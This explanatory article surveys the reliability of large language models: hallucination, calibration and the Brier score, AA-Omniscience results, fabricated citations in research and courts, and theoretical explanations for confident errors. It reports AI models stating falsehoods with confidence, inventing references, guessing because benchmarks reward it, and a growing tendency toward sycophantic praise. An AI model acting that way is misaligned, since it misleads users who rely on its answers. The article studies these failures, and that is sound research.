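# Reliability of large language models: reinforcement learning, retrieval and explanation methods compared

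## What does it mean for a language model to be reliable?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write software and carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Large language models are a type of foundation model, a term Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

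The best-known weakness of language models is hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the concern raised most often in an Anthropic study of the views of more than 80,000 people around the world.

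A model can be unreliable in several ways, however, and the birthday answers show more than one. The dates were wrong, changed between attempts, and came with no sign of doubt. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) define reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly. That is a fair summary, but a remedy can improve one of these qualities while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse, so it is useful to consider them separately.

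### How a model produces an answer

Agnes Tolley, a minor botanist invented for this example, was born on 14 March 1871. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text "The botanist Agnes Tolley was born on", the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It might assign 6% to "14", 5% to "3", 5% to "12" and almost nothing to "banana". The software then picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the month and the year. This process, called next-token prediction, produces a complete, well-formed date whether or not the training text mentioned Tolley's birth.

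The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and, at each position, adjust its weights (the numbers that govern its computations) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training reduces a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "14" and the model had assigned it 6%, the penalty is about 2.8; at 90% it would have been about 0.1. The model learns to fit the distribution of the fluent writing it is trained on, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no one marks the sentences in that writing as true or false.

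Pretraining produces a base model. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can recall from its weights, without looking anything up. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question about Tolley with another question, as if completing a quiz sheet. Developers therefore train it further, and all training after pretraining is called post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining contributes to hallucination because isolated facts follow no pattern, and that post-training contributes because most tests reward guessing.

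### Accuracy, grounding, calibration and stability

Factual accuracy is agreement between a model's statements and the world. A statement is grounded if the source that the model received or cites supports it. Yang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between factuality hallucinations and faithfulness hallucinations. Their example of a faithfulness hallucination is a summary that reports a company's record profits as significant losses. Their category is somewhat wider than a failure of grounding, since it also includes answers that ignore an instruction or contradict the model's own earlier text. Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Stability means giving the same substantive answer when the wording, the context or the run changes in ways that should not matter.

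An answer about Tolley can fail on any one of these and pass on the other three.

Suppose a user supplies a local history page that misprints a date as 14 May 1871, and the model answers "14 May 1871" and cites the page. The answer is perfectly grounded but false. The model may still be consistent, giving the same date however the question is worded. It may also be well calibrated if it attaches 80% confidence to answers of this kind and four in five of them are right, since this answer can be among the fifth that are wrong.

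Now suppose that the page records only her death. The model answers "14 March 1871", which is right, and again cites the page. Only grounding has failed. The date came from parametric knowledge, and a reader who follows the citation cannot check it there.

Suppose the page gives the correct date and the model reports it faithfully every time. The model is still poorly calibrated if it states 99% confidence in every answer of this type when only 70% of them are correct. Examining the Tolley answer alone would not reveal this fault, because calibration can only be assessed across many answers.

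Stability can fail even when accuracy does not. A model might give the correct date when a user asks when Tolley was born, but decline to answer when the user asks for her date of birth. It has stated nothing false or unsupported, yet whether the user learns the date depends on the wording. If the model instead gives a different date for each wording, accuracy has failed too, because at most one of the dates can be right. A model can also be stable and wrong, returning the same incorrect date every time, which can mislead users because people tend to take repetition as evidence.

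Average accuracy hides how much a model's answers vary with the wording of a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested a range of models on reworded versions of the same questions and counted right answers in several ways. Under the strict count, a question was correct only if the model answered every version correctly, while the lenient count required just one correct answer. Accuracy on the original wording fell between the two and was close to the average over rewordings. A score from one wording can therefore be a decent estimate of average performance without showing how many of the right answers would stay right if the questions were reworded.

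Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as having several dimensions, and Rabanser and colleagues apply this approach to AI agents, meaning models that take actions through software tools. Their scheme has four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the narrow sense of limited damage when something goes wrong. Stability as defined above covers their consistency and part of their robustness, and calibration falls under predictability. They separate these properties from accuracy because two agents can fail equally often, but if one always fails on the same recognisable tasks and the other fails at random, users can plan around only the first agent's failures.

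### Why accuracy is not enough

A model can also abstain on the Tolley question, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else scores abstention the same as an error. On such a test, a model with no information about Tolley will score higher on average by naming a day at random, since it has about a 1 in 365 chance of getting the day and month right.

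OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of factual questions that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI later published results on it for two of its 2025 models. The older one, o4-mini, ranks slightly higher on accuracy, with 24% of the questions correct against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini answered about 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%, a difference that matters to someone who intends to act on the answers.

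A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would never state a falsehood, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but nobody would use it. An evaluation therefore has to report how many questions a model attempts as well as how many it gets wrong. How to weigh the two depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work but is unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

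Even a model's measured accuracy depends on how its answers are graded. *Exact match*, a common method, compares each answer with a list of accepted forms, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that the list may lack a valid answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of small models with openly available weights, combined a prompt that made the models reason in writing before answering with a grading program that checked only the first character of the reply. On a multiple-choice test, apparent accuracy dropped by 72% to 88% in all five models tested this way. Two separate repairs recovered nearly all of the loss, which shows that the fault was in the grader.

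### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration comes from weather forecasting. On the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this requirement in 1982, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies it to language models. For a language model, questions take the place of days. The table shows invented results for two models that each answer 300 questions.

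| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if well calibrated | Right, if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | about 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | about 80 | 60 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Expected calibration error, the most common summary of such a table, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For the overconfident model, the gaps are 10, 20 and 30 points, so its error is 0.20.

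Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and the two figures may differ. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, just rescaling the token probabilities over the permitted answers changed the measured calibration error by 0.149 on average, which is large compared with the 0.20 in the example.

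A well-calibrated model's confidence can also be nearly useless. A model that gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. It lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)² over all answers, where *c* is the stated confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

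If the model gives Tolley's date with 80% confidence and is right, the answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total. If it is wrong, the answer adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Over 100 such answers, 80 of them right, the average score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. A second model that gave the same answers with 100% confidence would add nothing for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, for a score of 0.20. A third model also gets 80 right, but it gives 90% confidence to 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% to the other 20, of which 8 are right. It is as accurate and as well calibrated as the first model, so its better score of 0.12 comes entirely from discrimination.

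If the true chance of being right is *p*, the score's expected penalty for a stated confidence *c* is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest exactly when *c* = *p*. Either overstating or understating confidence raises the expected penalty. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

A study by Rabanser and colleagues shows that progress on calibration does not guarantee progress on discrimination. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents and asked each to rate its confidence after every task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling, discrimination had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. They acknowledge that the study's two benchmarks are too narrow a sample for broader conclusions.

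### Three families of remedies and a doubt about all of them

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) list retrieval, self-verification and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the effective ways to reduce hallucinations, but add that even state-of-the-art models hallucinate.

One way developers try to make language models more reliable is by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer, that a checker confirms, or that express doubt when the answer is uncertain.

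Another family of methods supplies the model with documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches text relevant to the question, such as a biography of Tolley, and adds it to the model's input before the model answers.

The remaining family of methods uses explanations and internal signals. An explanation may be text that the model writes, such as a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning before an answer. This text can have the same faults as the answer, and it may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Internal signals are measurements that researchers take of the model's computations. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those computations whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Such measurements do not depend on the model's account of its reasoning, though they can mislead in other ways.

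One sceptical view is that reinforcement learning, retrieval and explanation methods all change a model's behaviour without supplying what the base model lacks. On this view, a pretrained model learns which words are likely to follow which, but has no separate record of which statements are true and no dependable way to detect the limits of its information. One premise comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who warn that all models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proposes a specific defect, that models have no mechanism for estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge rather than from the question itself. If this view is right, each method should work in cases its rewards, documents or signals cover, and the old errors should return in other cases. Kalai and colleagues disagree, at least about hallucination.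 They consider it inevitable only for base models, since a system that abstains whenever it lacks the answer need not hallucinate.

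## How often are current models wrong, and is the rate falling?

On hard factual questions, the best language models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than the best models of a year earlier. Some know more, and others have largely stopped guessing. The clearest evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to the launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that an AI agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The questions are difficult, so the results do not show how often a model errs on everyday requests.

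### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

A response can be correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each incorrect one and gives nothing for abstaining. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know.

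Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets 4 wrong and abstains on 36. Its hallucination rate is 4/40, or 10%, and its net score is 60 − 4 = 56. The second gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, for a hallucination rate of 30/40, or 75%, and a net score of 30.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to answer correctly. It is not the share of answers that are false. The first model has a hallucination rate of 10%, but it got 4 of the 64 questions it attempted wrong, so about 6% of its answers were false. The difference between the two figures can be much larger. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong without ever abstaining has a hallucination rate of 100%, although 10% of its answers are false. A model that gets 5 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 90 has a rate of about 5%, although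 half of its answers are false. The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

### From barely above zero to 54

At the launch in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. All the others were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13. Gemini 3 Pro led because it answered more questions correctly (53%), but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

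In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table compares two leading models from each version of the test. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
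|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 53% | about 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but it gives wrong answers to roughly two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon is somewhat less accurate but guesses far less. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Carbon would drop to about 45 and Fable 5.1 to about 2.

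Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions from v1.1 that had become too easy to tell models apart. Most models therefore score lower on the new version, so the change cannot explain the rise in the top scores and probably hides some of it. There is also little sign that developers trained their models on the test. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. When it compared 86 models on v1.1, they scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

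Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can't be above 46, which means Argon answers fewer than half of the questions correctly and abstains on most of the others. Press reports have confused the two Google models. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate close to Argon's, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but the benchmark's own page lists Carbon at 11%. Tom's Hardware also reports that Google offered Carbon to cyber defenders first, with wider access to follow, so most people could not yet use the top-scoring model.

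### Do models still invent references?

Made-up references are among the easier hallucinations to detect, because anyone can search for the cited work. Two analyses of them from 2026 reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile.

In the more optimistic study, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of effect size against model release date and used it to estimate the effect size on 30 September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

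Queen and Zou repeated a 2023 experiment in which Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and checked whether the cited works existed. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 55% of the references were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were among those that rarely invented a reference, though some others still did. They class the 2023 finding as expired, along with the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Hallucination in specialised subjects and the invention of software package names have only weakened. One form of sycophancy, praise that follows the user's preference, has grown stronger.

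Queen and Zou's work has not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that they posted it directly online and argues that months of review would probably have made the results stale. That is a reasonable defence of publishing quickly, but the 50 reproductions still need an independent check. A trend fitted to 20 models may also describe any one of them poorly, and Queen and Zou say that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models.

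The other analysis is much less encouraging. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. They searched four bibliographic indexes for every title the models gave and checked possible matches by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any index.

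Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Among the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Of each developer's models, the smallest one tested produced the fewest references that the researchers could verify.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 also show how much abstention affects such a ranking. It declined 52.1% of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details, and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore gave fewer false references in total, but each reference it gave was more likely to be invented than one from Sonnet 4.5.

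Many references to real papers also contained errors. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title and at least one identifier led to the same real paper. By this definition, 77.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's references and 76.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were verifiable. But Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of its verifiable references, compared with 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. No model gave references that were correct in every field more than 54.6% of the time.

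### Why the two analyses differ

The choice of models is part of the explanation. Topaz and colleagues averaged over responses from models released between March 2023 and May 2026, many of them small. Queen and Zou estimated the trend's value at the end of September 2026, and the two recent models they single out are newer than any in the biomedical study. Even the 35.3% for 2026 models is an average over systems that performed very differently. None of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all from 2026, can have fabricated more than a quarter of its responses, so the other two 2026 models must have done considerably worse than the average.

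The tasks in the prompts also differed. A model writing a literature review chooses what to cite and can keep to famous papers mentioned often in its training text. In the biomedical study, the model had to supply a missing reference for a specific passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, that reference was a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that asking for complete bibliographic details may produce different rates from ordinary use.

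Their models also had no web search. Academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus retrieve real papers before citing them. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, reviewed such tools and concluded that they almost never invent a reference, so researchers who use them should see far fewer fabrications than the biomedical study found. Search would help explain the gap between the two analyses only if the models in the Stanford tests could use it.

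Finally, a finding can count as "expired" even if new models still make the error fairly often. The threshold here is a fifth of the original 55%, or 11%, so a typical new model could invent one reference in ten and still meet it. Claude Opus 4.8 would meet it at 10.2%, in a study whose title calls reference generation unreliable. The results are therefore compatible. The newest large models invent references much less often than ChatGPT did in 2023, but many models still in use, particularly small ones without search, invent them frequently.

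### More errors in print and in court

The total number of errors can rise even as the error rate per answer falls, because people now use language models for far more of their writing. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports an audit, also led by Topaz, of papers in the medical index PubMed. About one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase. Topaz and colleagues report that 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery were fabricated.

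The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. That timing suggests the tools contributed but doesn't prove it, and the audit itself used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises coverage in the journal *Nature*, Topaz says the rise probably reflects wider use of language models, including older ones. One paper in 277 is still a tiny share compared with the fabrication rates his group measured in the models themselves, presumably because most authors find their references in other ways or check them.

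Courts have the same problem. According to Voss, a public database listed 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI by June 2026, compared with about 200 twelve months before. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Voss's article reports these figures second-hand, and its number for Gemini 4 Carbon conflicts with the benchmark page, so they are best treated as approximate. The count also misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and it can grow simply because judges and opposing lawyers have started looking for them.

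Far more people see Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, than ask a model for legal citations. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the startup Oumi for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches, using questions from SimpleQA. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. But over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

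Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is partly fair because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed in a preliminary screening, so the error rate on ordinary searches may well be lower. Oumi also relied on an AI model to check the answers. But at Google's volume, even a small error rate produces many false statements. The Decoder estimates that a 9% rate would mean millions of wrong answers an hour.

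In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in AI Overviews, as Voss reports. Search engines have long had legal protection on the grounds that they only display what others have published. The court instead treated an overview as Google's "own statement", which removes that protection. It is not yet clear whether other courts inside or outside the European Union will adopt the same reasoning.

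## Why does training produce confident false statements?

Language models almost never misspell a common word, but a model that has no record of a person's birthday may still state one confidently. A model can learn spelling because it follows rules that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no rule. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to labelling photographs of pets. With millions of examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes however advanced it was.

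In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically. Their main theorem, on pretraining, shows that a base model should produce errors even if its training text contains none.

### Generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

The theorem links two tasks for a model, generating statements and classifying plausible statements as valid or invalid. True answers and "I don't know" both count as valid. Half of the statements to be classified come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are chosen at random from all the plausible errors.

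Any base model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as answering "valid" when that probability is above a cut-off of 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
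- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is tiny for most facts, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives to those same statements.

A model has no information about the birthdays of people who, like Tolley, never appear in its training text. Leaving "I don't know" aside, a question about such a birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies all the valid answers, which make up half the test, and err_iiv is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so *δ* is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate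 of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. The model generates any error it rates above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The opposite mistake is to rate a valid statement below the cut-off. If such statements make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model must generate low-rated statements about 30% of the time. There are too few valid statements, each with too little probability, to account for that 30%, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

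### The assumption of calibration

The theorem implies that, for facts a model cannot learn, the model either makes errors or is badly calibrated. A model that always replied "I don't know" would be an example of the second case. It would make no errors, but it would put all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so the term *δ* would be close to 1 and the inequality would not require any errors.

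Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If the model gives too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the training penalty. Training keeps adjusting the weights until no such easy reduction remains. This reasoning requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also covers calibration at only one cut-off, which is a much weaker condition than the calibration forecasters aim for.

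OpenAI's 2023 measurements provide some direct evidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala cite these measurements in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the 2024 precursor to the theorem, but note that their proof requires calibration of generated text, which differs from calibration on a multiple-choice exam.

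Post-training can deliberately break the assumption, so Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) concludes from impossibility theorems about general problem solvers that hallucination is inevitable. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Gumaan's argument concerns models that keep answering an open-ended range of questions.

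### Facts that appear only once

Predicting an error rate from the theorem requires knowing how many facts the training text lacks. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new.

Suppose a training corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the corpus's only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further birthday statements from the same source would concern a person whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model can only guess these birthdays, and it will almost always guess wrong, so its overall error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

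The 20 million singletons matter because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing. The model need not get the singletons themselves wrong, since it may have memorised many of them.

The exact bound subtracts several corrections from the singleton rate sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections remove about 2 percentage points, leaving a minimum of 18%. With only a million examples, they remove about 12 points and the minimum drops to 8%. The round figure of 20% thus holds only for very large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so no method of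 proof could raise the minimum much further.

The result requires the right answers to be random and independent of one another. Birthdays fit this description well, but birthplaces fit it less well because a person's name or career can hint at them. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic but expect even more errors when it fails.

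Kalai and Vempala had derived a similar bound for models that generate text without a question and never abstain. Their example was posts about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates. They doubt that larger training sets would solve the problem, because in many kinds of data the share of items that occur once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, and because developers remove duplicates from their training text.

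*Innovation* (2026) shows that this earlier bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen facts. Miao and Kearns tested whether real models follow the predicted pattern in a 2026 study, and Kalai and colleagues describe its results as largely supporting the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

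### When the fact was in the training text

The singleton explanation does not account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors, publishers and indexes all list the same papers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn. Limited capacity could also explain errors on other rare facts, such as those a model has seen three or four times.

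The validity theorem covers errors caused by poor representation, because a model that represents something poorly will also classify it poorly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found the single D. Nothing was missing from the training text, and a better procedure fixed the error.

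Errors in the training text are a simpler cause. A model that learns to reproduce what people write also reproduces their misconceptions, and facts that were true when written go out of date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this cause but do not analyse it formally. They note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Fine-tuning can add errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. One plausible explanation is that such examples train the model to give specific answers that its existing knowledge does not support, and that it then does the same on other questions.

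### Strong associations that override known facts

A model can also have every fact it needs and still answer wrongly. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested for this kind of failure.

Hu and colleagues paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but relativity is strongly associated with Einstein. The models had no web search. In separate questions, the researchers checked whether each model knew the relevant fact about each scientist.

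The table gives the results for 2,925 questions. In the "names only" condition, the model received the two names and the description. In the other, it also received both scientists' profiles. The last column shows the share of names-only errors for which the model answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Errors with both facts known |
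|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Missing knowledge did make errors more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning, for example, was wrong on 19% of the questions for which it knew both facts and on 40% of the rest. But in six of the eight settings, most errors occurred when the model knew both facts. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 only slightly, while Gemini did marginally worse. Gemini's low error rates may be misleading because it helped write the questions.

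A second test used 500 everyday choices like the car wash. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. The question contains all the necessary information. DeepSeek got 36.4% of the choices wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the frequency of associations in the training text. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer rise as the misleading association becomes more common relative to the correct one. The derivation depends heavily on the assumption that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two candidates. They also give a looser version in which the question can shift the balance by a limited amount.

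Their data rule out the simplest form of the idea, that models pick the more famous scientist. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as between a person and an award. They could not check this because the developers do not release their training text. The study is therefore much better evidence that models fail to use facts they have than evidence of why they fail.

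Hu and colleagues' explanation also does not contradict the theorem about birthdays. The theorem explains why models guess at missing facts, whereas Hu and colleagues explain why models misuse available facts and exclude from their claims anything invented because of missing knowledge.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. If a test gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score, however unsure the model is. This matters even if developers don't train on the tests, because they use the scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models.

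Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance could still score lower (3 or 4 points) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

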